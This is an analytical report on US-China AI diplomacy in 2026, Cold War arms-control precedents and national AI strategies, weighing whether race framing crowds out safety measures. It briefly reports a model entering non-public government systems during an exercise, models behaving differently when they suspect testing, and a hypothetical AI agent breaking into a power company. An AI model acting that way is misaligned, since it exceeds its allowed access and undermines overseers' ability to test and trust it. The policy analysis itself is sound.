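US and Chinese economic officials discussed a plan for an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of serious AI accidents, on the Sunday before the Washington summit, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). By the end of Xi's visit, the two governments had agreed to set one up. They had also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). China's foreign ministry said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to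 ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Trump accepted the channel in the same week that he rejected almost every other measure. On 22 September he told the United Nations that the United States would encourage AI and refuse any global mechanism to control it. Two days later, hours before his talks with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he wrote, meaning the Department of Justice. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, presents this post alongside the Chinese account of the talks, in which Xi said that AI must stay under human control and Trump said that the two countries should cooperate more on it.

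Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Earlier that month he had told reporters "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). So he turned down guardrails because the United States might lose its lead, and agreed to a channel that would not affect that lead, as relative-gains theory predicts. But Trump had also called fears about AI a hoax that month, which may be enough to explain why he turned down guardrails.

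Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further than Trump in a speech in New York on 10 November, which The Straits Times also reports. He expected the two countries to tell each other how best to test advanced models before release and how to keep people in charge of the technology. He also said their interests would not always coincide and nobody should have illusions about their differences.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

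After meeting Xi again on 19 November, Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). He meant only minimal guardrails and said the two leaders had not discussed what these would be (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)), so this was not a clear reversal of his position in September. On the same day he again opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

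The most specific claim came from Bessent the next day. In a television interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved when armed forces use AI. He described the agreement in two ways. In the broad version, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, so a person would presumably have to approve each target that a drone attacks. In the narrow version, AI may not act on its own in "major military actions", so a general could order an offensive and leave the choice of targets to machines. Neither version defines "involved", so an officer who gets four seconds to approve a machine's recommendation could arguably count.

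Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". This is plausible for the narrow version. A major operation takes days or weeks to prepare, so requiring a human decision to launch it adds almost no delay, and an army gives up very little by accepting that requirement. The claim is much less plausible for the broad version. A crew defending a ship against a swarm of drones may have seconds to react, and could lose the ship if a person had to take part in every decision. Bessent himself did not think the competition was over, since he said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

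The American and Chinese accounts of the year's agreements match on some points and diverge on others.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the technology** | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "AI", in the announcement of the same agreement |
| **Dialogue on risks and benefits** | Agreed | Agreed |
| **Incident channel** | Agreed | Agreed |
| **Guardrails, before and during the September talks** | Trump: China also wants to leave AI as it is | Xi: the two sides can jointly prevent misuse and abuse |
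| **Exchange of testing methods** | Bessent: expected | Not among the subjects in the public summary |
| **Humans in major military actions** | Bessent: agreed | Xi called for AI to stay under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

The last row is the most important. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's own view and mentions no agreement about armed forces. China may have agreed in private and seen no reason to publicise it, or Bessent may have heard a general remark about human control and reported it as a military commitment. Until Beijing confirms his version, it is safer to treat the agreement as an American description of a conversation. By 28 November, neither side had explained how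 the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin, also on 19 November, had a similar outcome on nuclear weapons. Since his first term, Trump has wanted a treaty between the three powers to reduce their arsenals. China has always refused, saying that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. The three leaders instead reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, with no timetable. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. China's objection about relative position prevented a treaty, but China still agreed to the dialogue.

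### Older agreements of the same kind

Xi had already accepted one limit on military AI. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, he and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement in their own accounts of the meeting, which did not happen with Bessent's agreement. The commitment required little of either side, since the United States had already adopted the same rule in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and no leader has an obvious wish to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war.

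Secrecy makes it hard to know how firmly states hold to a rule of keeping humans in the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system that would launch its missiles if an attack killed the leadership. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), it rejected that system and built Perimeter, which left the last step to a few officers in a deep bunker. The Soviet Union kept humans in the decision though no agreement required it to. But the American public learned of Perimeter only in 1993, and until then no outsider could have checked whether the officers were there.

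The hotline of 1963 is the usual model for an incident channel. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and partly to save time, Khrushchev announced over the radio that he would withdraw his missiles. The following June the two governments agreed to install a direct link, a pair of teleprinter circuits with no telephone. Each side wrote in its own language and supplied the coding tapes for its own messages, and the coding machines were a commercial Norwegian model, so neither side had to reveal its own encryption methods. The operators exchanged test messages around the clock.

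The hotline was useful during the Six-Day War of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it and told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over the hotline that they were going only to investigate. Soviet vessels were following the American fleet and might otherwise have reported the aircraft as the start of an attack on Egypt or Syria.

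The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 went further, because it changed how the two navies behaved. American and Soviet ships had spent the 1960s following, blocking and buzzing each other, and in May 1967 Soviet destroyers collided with the American destroyer *Walker* on two successive days. Under the agreement, captains had to keep clear of each other's formations, signal before manoeuvring and stop practising attacks by pointing guns at the other side's ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy had, how it armed them or where it sent them. In 1985 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, although he was building up the fleet as fast as he could to compete with the Soviet one.

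### Sharing a safety device with an enemy

Rivals have also told each other how to make weapons safer, which is the closest precedent for Bessent's exchange of testing methods. Around 1960 American laboratories developed the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe. His officials wanted the Soviet Union to have something similar, since a missile launched without Soviet authorisation would have hit the United States. In December 1962 a Defense Department lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech.

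In the 1990s China asked for help with such locks, and the Clinton administration refused. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares episodes like these in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) and argues that much depends on how complicated the technology is. If a device is simple, a rival may need to hear little more than that it exists and works. If it is complicated, scientists from the two countries have to work together long enough to pass on know-how that nobody has written down, which requires trust and shows the rival more. A speech about locks revealed nothing about the inside of an American warhead, but engineers helping China fit them might have revealed something.

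Some of what evaluators know about AI could pass between rivals as easily as McNaughton's idea did. One government could tell the other that models behave differently when they suspect a test, or that a safeguard that resists one attack often fails against several combined, without disclosing anything about its own models. Sharing exact test questions is riskier, because a developer who has them can train a model to pass, which ruins the test for both countries. Sharing methods for provoking a model into dangerous behaviour is riskier still, because those methods can double as instructions for misusing the model.

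Sharing safety measures is harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. A coded lock makes a bomb safer but no more powerful, whereas a test that detects when a model fails to follow its instructions helps the developer build one that does, which customers and armies also want. Sharing good tests therefore gives a rival more than sharing locks did. It may still be worth doing, but a government that counts relative gains would probably share general lessons and keep its best tests to itself.

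### What the accepted measures have in common

| Measure | What each side gives up | What each side gets for itself | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of coded locks, 1962 | Almost nothing | Less danger from a rogue Soviet launch (for the United States) | That the device exists |
| Hotline, 1963 | The price of the link and its operators | A way to explain itself in a crisis | Only what the sender writes |
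| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Some freedom to harass the other navy | Fewer collisions involving its own ships | Little that sailors could not already see |
| Human control of nuclear decisions, 2024 | An option that neither leader seems to want | Leaders keep their own authority | Nothing |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Staff time, and some secrecy each time it is used | Early warning of the rival's accidents | Whatever the warning contains |
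| Humans in major military actions, 2026 | Little, if it covers only the decision to launch them | Commanders keep control of their own forces | Nothing |

All six measures in the table require little sacrifice, give each side its own benefit and disclose almost nothing. The relative-gains formula predicts that rivals will keep accepting measures like these while they compete. The Incidents at Sea agreement required the most sacrifice, since captains on both sides had to stop doing something they thought useful. It is also the only one that visibly changed what armed forces did from day to day.

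The pattern is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because two governments that thought only about shared danger would also begin with measures that require little of them, which are the easiest to agree on. Better evidence comes from cases where the same rivals considered two measures at about the same time and accepted only one. China accepted talks on nuclear risk in Shenzhen but rejected talks on reducing arsenals. Trump accepted the incident channel but refused guardrails that he thought might affect the lead. In both cases, the rejected measure would probably have reduced the danger more.

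Negotiations on autonomous weapons will further test whether rivals accept limits while they compete. On 21 November 2026, two days after the Shenzhen summit, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, after 13 years of discussion (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). Experts have two years to write a text, and the governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

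A ban on such weapons could be a large sacrifice for a strong military power, so it's unsurprising that the governments could agree to draft rules but not on whether to be bound by them. Drafters can also reduce the sacrifice by defining the weapons narrowly. China told the same forum in 2022 that it wanted to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they have started, and few armies would want those. The conference works by consensus, so any of the major powers can block a text that would require a larger sacrifice from it.

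### Is it only talk?

Critics could fairly call most of what Trump and Xi agreed "cheap talk", the economists' term for messages a sender can send without giving anything up or committing to anything. The public statements on the incident channel do not specify who will staff it, which incidents call for a warning or what either side should do after receiving one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had not announced a date for the November round of the dialogue.

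The missing threshold is the least serious of these gaps. The 1963 hotline agreement set no threshold for using the link beyond "in time of emergency". In the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, the two superpowers listed what they had to report, including any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and any planned missile launch beyond national territory in the direction of the other country. A first list for AI could be just as short. OpenAI has disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for health statistics. A similar intrusion by a model into a Chinese ministry's system would be an obvious candidate for the list.

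The lack of staff matters more. The hotline between Washington and Moscow had operators at both ends from the first day, and in 1987 the superpowers added risk reduction centres that were open day and night. China and the United States have had military telephone links since 2008, but China suspended several military talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call. Beijing has treated such contacts partly as a favour it can withdraw, whereas Washington and Moscow kept their hotline working through much worse quarrels. A channel that closes whenever relations are bad would be unavailable when a false alarm is most dangerous.

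A state may also not believe a rival's warning. Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory breaks into a Chinese power company, and Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is a deliberate attack. If Washington tells Beijing it was an accident, that doesn't help much, because an attacker would say the same. A message is convincing only if an attacker would be less likely to send it than a government whose model had really escaped. The table uses invented figures for how likely each would be to send three kinds of message.

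| Message from Washington | Chance that an attacker sends it | Chance that it is sent after a real accident | Beijing's remaining suspicion of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was an accident", after Beijing complains | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| The same, before Beijing has noticed anything | 20% | 60% | 13% |
| The same, early, with details that let the company shut the agent out | 5% | 50% | 4% |

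Beijing could believe an early warning with technical details because sending it gives up something that an attacker would want to keep. But the warning would also tell a rival that an American company had lost control of a model, and roughly how good that model was at breaking into networks. A government strongly concerned about its relative position could sincerely sign the agreement, since setting up the channel gives away almost nothing, and still hesitate to send a useful message that can reveal a great deal.

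A working channel also makes silence more suspicious. In the second row, a government that has had a real accident sends an early warning 60 percent of the time, and an attacker does so 20 percent of the time. If no warning arrives and Beijing then discovers the break-in, its suspicion of an attack should rise from 30 percent to 46 percent. This gives Washington a reason to report quickly, but it can report only what it knows. American companies notify their government of such incidents voluntarily, so a company that waits a week to report could make an accident look like an attack.

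Outsiders cannot check the promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, because a strike ordered by a person looks the same as one ordered by a machine. The Incidents at Sea agreement had no inspectors and needed none, because each captain could see whether the other ship kept its distance. The promise about military decisions has to rest on each government's own wish to control its forces. That wish is strong when the decision is whether to start a war, but weaker during a battle, when an army that removes the human may gain a few seconds over one that does not, and neither could prove that it had kept to the rule.

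## What national AI strategies say and promise

In a national AI strategy, unlike in a joint statement with a rival, a government can decide alone which dangers to mention, which safety measures to promise and whether to make them binding. If treating AI as a contest leads governments to drop safety measures, strategies that start by describing AI as a race should promise fewer and weaker measures than strategies that start by describing it as a danger. Ten documents from the United States, China, Britain, the European Union and India only partly fit this expectation.

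### The American order of 2023 and its revocation

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), which credits AI with potential for "both promise and peril". Its main safety measure required companies building "dual-use foundation models" to tell the government what they were training, how they guarded the weights and how the models performed in red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. To impose this requirement, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence.

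The definition covered models that could seriously help people make weapons or attack computer networks, and models that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Until NIST wrote guidance, companies also had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could copy itself. Binding American policy therefore covered loss of control in 2023, although the American testing centre's list of "demonstrable risks" does not include it.

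At first the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would take about 12 days to train a reportable model.

The reporting duty gave the government no power to stop a model. Biden wanted to address AI's risks "without unduly reducing its benefits". The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

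Biden also wanted the United States to lead in AI, but he wrote that leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes". He promised to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". But he told the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might help in cyber attacks.

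President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, though people often credit his AI order of 23 January. Biden's order was the 59th of 78 orders and memoranda that Executive Order 14148 cancelled, on subjects from climate to immigration. Trump gave no reason specific to AI. In their 2024 platform, Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology.

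Trump set out the new policy three days later in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), committing the country to "global AI dominance". He told officials to suspend, revise or rescind anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way. He complained of ideological bias and named no rival. These texts suggest that party politics influenced the repeal at least as much as competition with China did, although Trump's advisers said a lot about China elsewhere.

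### A race plan with safety measures in it

The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) followed in July. Its signatories, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, begin by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, which it must win as it won the space race. But about six of the plan's 30 headings concern testing AI, making it more secure or preparing for accidents and misuse. Three of the measures are surprisingly close to what people worried about AI safety ask for:

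- The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, should lead a programme on AI control, robustness and interpretability, which is the study of why a model produces the output it does. The plan concedes that developers often can't explain this, and adds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake.
- The government should test frontier models for cyber and weapons risks in partnership with their developers. Because America leads, the plan reasons, dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have.
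- Institutions that receive federal research money should have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both the orders and the customers. The signatories want enforcement here, "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

In the first two, the case for safety rests on the contest itself, because the army needs models it can predict and the country ahead sees new dangers first. In the relative-gains formula, these measures have a high private benefit *p*, so a government can want them at any *w*. This is good evidence against the simple claim that talk of a race crowds out safety.

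The plan does not specify funding for the research or require AI developers to have their models tested. The military's reason for wanting interpretability may also influence what researchers study. An army wants to know whether a system will perform as ordered, and could lose interest before researchers establish what a much more capable model would do if it stopped following orders.

The signatories give several reasons for leaving out stronger rules. They say that companies need freedom from red tape to keep America in the lead, that AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and, quoting Vice President Vance, that onerous regulation would unfairly benefit incumbents. Only the first reason involves a rival. Vance has also appealed to the rivalry with China. Arbel and Tokson quote his concern that if America paused for safety, people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated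 A.I."

The next table compares the plan with Biden's order and with the order Trump signed in June 2026, published in the Federal Register.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests for dangerous abilities** | Developers must report results | Government tests with developers' cooperation | Cyber abilities only, with developers' cooperation |
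| **Loss of control** | Part of the definition of a covered model | Research on control and interpretability | Not mentioned |
| **Large training runs** | Companies must report them | No duty | No duty |
| **Theft of models** | Companies must report how they guard weights | Government helps companies guard their work | Protection from theft by adversaries is stated policy |
| **Rivals' projects** | Planned reports on foreigners using American cloud services | Intelligence on foreign projects; tighter chip controls | Not covered |

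The duties on American companies disappeared after 2023, while protection against theft remained. The Action Plan also went further than Biden's order in monitoring and slowing rivals. This pattern roughly matches what the formula predicts as *w* rises. But a change of party would produce much the same table, since Republicans had objected to the reporting duties from the start.

The administration also wants to remove binding rules made by the states. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that a December 2025 order protects companies from "inconsistent and costly" state laws. The Justice Department then set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override some of them.

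Later American texts rely on cooperation from companies. The June order's requirements fall mostly on the government. It directs agencies to strengthen their own cyber defences and sets up a clearinghouse, which companies may join, for finding and fixing software flaws. On 29 September the White House presented another executive order alongside its accord with AI companies. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

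### China: shared governance and self-reliance

China published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. It describes AI as a possible "international public good" that brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. Its 13 points include risk assessments, a system for testing models, shared information about threats, emergency response and more research on interpretability. It lists a broader range of safety measures than the American plan, but it appeals to "all parties" and sets no deadlines, penalties or duties specific to China.

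The Chinese Communist Party's proposals for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan, adopted in October 2025, call for much greater self-reliance in science and technology, "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies, and the capture of the "commanding heights" in applying AI to industry. The party wants China to win the strategic initiative amid fierce international competition. On safety, the proposals briefly promise to improve AI laws, standards and ethical rules. In August 2025 the government had already set a target of 90 percent adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2030.

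The two documents can be reconciled without dismissing the governance plan as propaganda, because a country that is behind gains from sharing. If governments pooled research, kept models open and stopped restricting chips, the United States would give up more than China. China's earlier *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) makes this connection openly, opposing technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt AI supply chains. In the formula, the large *g* from this kind of cooperation is a concern for China's rival, so a Chinese government with a high *w* could support it as sincerely as one with a *w* of 0. Telling them apart would take a proposal that made the world safer but required China to give up some of its own progress, and the governance plan contains none.

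China does bind its companies through other rules. Since August 2023, any provider offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. These rules mostly control the content models generate for the public. They show that the Chinese state is willing to slow a product for reasons it cares about, even while trying to catch up.

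### Britain: from the race to the line in the sand

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, introduced Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025 with a call to "win the global race". One of the plan's 50 recommendations was to expand public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. It also recommended that the government keep expanding the AI Safety Institute's research on testing. It proposed no new duties for frontier developers, although Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models.

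Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, talks about danger. He wants the G20 to turn the four guardrails he proposed in November 2026 into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists them:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
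- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

So far the compact is only an aim, and it has no text. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. The announcement doesn't specify who would enforce the guardrails or what would happen to a company that ignored them.

Britain's position in the contest barely changed between January 2025 and November 2026. It was a distant third or worse at both dates, so a theory that position determines language can't explain why its language changed. Burnham attributes his alarm to what the institute and the heads of AI companies have told him about the speed of progress. If he is right, the cause was a change in beliefs about the shared danger. Diplomatic ambition may also have contributed. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*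 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had been presenting Britain as an "honest broker" since September, and a broker needs a problem that the other parties share.

His domestic policy differs less from Starmer's than his language does. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament. A government with a *w* of 0 could well do the same. Most frontier developers are abroad, so a British law would reduce the shared risk only a little, and British companies would bear the cost. Every other country can use the same reasoning to justify waiting.

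Burnham does promise binding rules elsewhere. A cyber security bill would require operators of essential services such as water and energy to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that cut corners. The Budget also adds £500 million for cyber defences, frontier AI testing and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement doesn't say how much goes to testing.

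### Europe and India: restraint on rules without an arms race

The European Commission published its *AI Continent Action Plan* in April 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology policy, said that "the global race for AI is far from over". The plan is mostly about catching up. It proposes up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each and aims to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years. For safety, it relies on the EU's 2024 AI Act and promises to make compliance simpler.

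The AI Act puts its heaviest product rules on "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants, scoring credit and marking exams. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It postponed that deadline by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

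Military rivalry can explain very little of the delay. The AI Act exempts military systems, so no European army gained time from it. The Commission cited unfinished technical standards and the costs for European business. Both reasons are plausible. Companies can hardly design products to standards that haven't been written, and the Commission first suggested starting the duties once the standards were ready, and no later than the two new dates. But the delay was also part of a wider campaign to make European companies more competitive, so relative position also mattered, in the form of market share.

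The EU left in place its duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American companies, and postponed duties that fall on many European ones. A government protecting its own industry would make the same choice. However, developers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice to follow, so readiness also explains the difference. The Omnibus also added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. It barely affects respectable companies, so it is easy to adopt at any *w*.

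India has the least to lose if frontier AI development slows, because none of the leading models are Indian. Its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published *AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. The guidelines list loss of control among the risks and propose a national database of AI incidents, a safety institute and voluntary commitments from companies. They also adopt the principle of "innovation over restraint" and conclude that existing laws are enough for now. The stated reason is that India wants to use AI for development, in its farms, clinics and schools, and fears that early rules would slow its spread. India has serious military rivals, including China, but the guidelines do not cite these rivalries as a reason to avoid regulation.

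### The answers side by side

| Document | Contest, danger or both | Main safety measures | Binding on AI developers? | Reason for not going further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US order 14110, 2023** | Both | Reports on training, security and red-teaming | Yes, but only to report | Keeping AI's benefits |
| **US Action Plan, 2025** | Contest, with some dangers | Testing, interpretability research, DNA screening | No | Leadership, red tape, fairness to new companies |
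| **US order 14409, June 2026** | Both, mainly cyber danger | Early government access to models | No | Regulation would stifle innovation |
| **China's governance plan, 2025** | Shared danger and opportunity | Risk assessment, testing, sharing of threat information | No | None given |
| **China's five-year plan, 2026–30** | Contest | Better AI laws and ethical rules | Not in itself | None given |
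| **UK Opportunities Plan, 2025** | Contest | Support for the testing institute | No | Growth and adoption |
| **UK Manchester Compact, proposed 2026** | Danger | Human control, incident reports, outside checks | Not yet decided | International agreement comes first |
| **EU AI Continent plan, 2025** | Commercial contest | Help with complying with the AI Act | Not in itself | Simpler rules for business |
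| **EU Digital Omnibus, 2026** | Mainly neither; concerned with cost | Ban on nudification apps | Yes, with high-risk duties postponed | Missing standards, cost |
| **India's guidelines, 2025** | Mainly opportunity, with dangers | Incident database, safety institute | No | Development and adoption |

Only two of the ten documents put legal duties on AI developers, and neither treats AI purely as a danger. Burnham's proposal, which comes closest to treating it that way, has no legal force. So how a document frames AI is a poor guide to whether its measures are binding. India avoids binding rules even though it has no lead to protect, and Britain does the same with no realistic hope of gaining one. The EU delayed some of its binding rules without a military reason to do so. The cost to domestic companies explains these three cases better than rivalry between states does.

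How a government frames AI helps predict which safety measures it chooses and how it defends them. When American officials write about a race, they defend testing as early warning of enemy capabilities and interpretability as a way to field better weapons. Burnham defends outside checks by citing the danger of losing control. Both approaches include testing, but they differ in how openly they work with other countries. Burnham is offering his institute's expertise abroad, while the American plan warns against international bodies that promote "burdensome regulations" or let Chinese companies shape standards.

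### How much the words prove

The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked the American plan's 103 recommendations against public evidence up to 27 August 2026. The administration had completed a public output for 7, had partly carried out 54 and was working on 9. The auditors could not verify the other 33. They found that agencies had the strongest record on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document.

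That helps evaluations, which end in a published report. The testing centre has produced several, though the auditors found no public evidence of how other agencies use them when they buy or deploy AI. DNA screening did worse, because thirteen months after the plan asked for enforcement, the auditors found no new government-wide system for it, only a 2024 framework that still relies on suppliers' own attestations. Some of the work may be secret. The audit also found no completed data centres or shorter permit times that it could credit to the plan, though the White House plainly wanted both, so its findings don't show that the administration neglected safety in particular.

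Officials can also carry out only part of a strategy's instructions. The Action Plan directed the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively while making sure it was secure and reliable. Six months later, Hegseth ordered aggressive adoption and listed testing among the obstacles to it.

A document's intended audience affects how far to trust it. China's governance plan is addressed to foreign governments. China's five-year plan guides ministries and provinces that have to show results, so it is probably better evidence of what Chinese officials will do. The American Action Plan is written for agencies, voters and investors at once, which may be why it can promise dominance and also admit ignorance about how AI models work. The admission is more believable than the promise, because a government trying to sell American AI abroad gains little by admitting this.

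Some of the most important texts are secret, including the voluntary testing framework of August 2026. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. The public documents make American policy look laxer than it is if the framework's tests are demanding, or stricter than it is if they are weak.

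The reasons leaders give are even weaker evidence. In May 2026 Trump cited America's lead over China when he called off the AI security order, but twelve days later he signed a text that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls nearly identical. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that earlier drafts asked companies for 90 days of early access, while the signed order asks for up to 30. The cut would fit Trump's stated worry if the draft he rejected still had the longer period, since 60 days matter a good deal to someone protecting a lead of a few months, but the reports don't establish that it did. When the White House explained on the day of signing why it would not oversee all new models, it did not mention China. It said such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation",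 according to O'Brien (2026) in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

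## Does the framing cause the choice or justify it?

In 2026, the Trump administration's reasons for resisting oversight changed within two weeks, so it may not have been acting on any of them. If officials talk about a race while refusing safety measures, that therefore doesn't show that the talk made them refuse.

The framing causes a refusal if the same government would have accepted the measure without that framing. In the relative-gains formula, this depends on the government's initial *w*. Suppose race talk raises *w* from 0.3 to 0.6. The table applies that increase to three measures from the earlier example, with the same invented values.

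| Measure | Value at *w* = 0.3 | Value at *w* = 0.6 | Effect of the race talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing development | −0.5 | −2 | None, because the government refuses either way |
| Testing models and publishing the full results | 0.6 | −0.3 | The government drops the measure |
| Testing models and keeping the results secret | 0.9 | 0.3 | None, because the government accepts either way |

On these numbers, race talk did not affect the refusal to pause, which attracts the most attention. Such talk changes decisions about measures that a government could easily have accepted or rejected.

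### Race talk as a danger in itself

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an early warning about the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) draws on their paper to explain that people who see research as a fierce competition may come to see ethical precautions as impediments and remove them. Hegseth's list of "blockers" is close to what these writers predicted, but he could have drawn it up for other reasons, and neither paper offers a way to tell.

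In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject with evidence about China. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to *Against racing to AGI*, he found no support for the story in China's public rhetoric, its investment or the way it concentrates its resources.

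Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is based on later research he took part in, gives examples. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as a state AGI project would need to. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

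This evidence comes from China's public activity, so it could miss a secret project. Chinese leaders also use the language of contest. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes Xi telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. So the rivalry is real, although Americans may have invented the idea that China is racing to superintelligence.

American talk of an AI race can still influence China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there had complained about the plan's opening line, which declares a race for global dominance. The participant said the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is only one remark, but the participant was in a position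 to see the effect.

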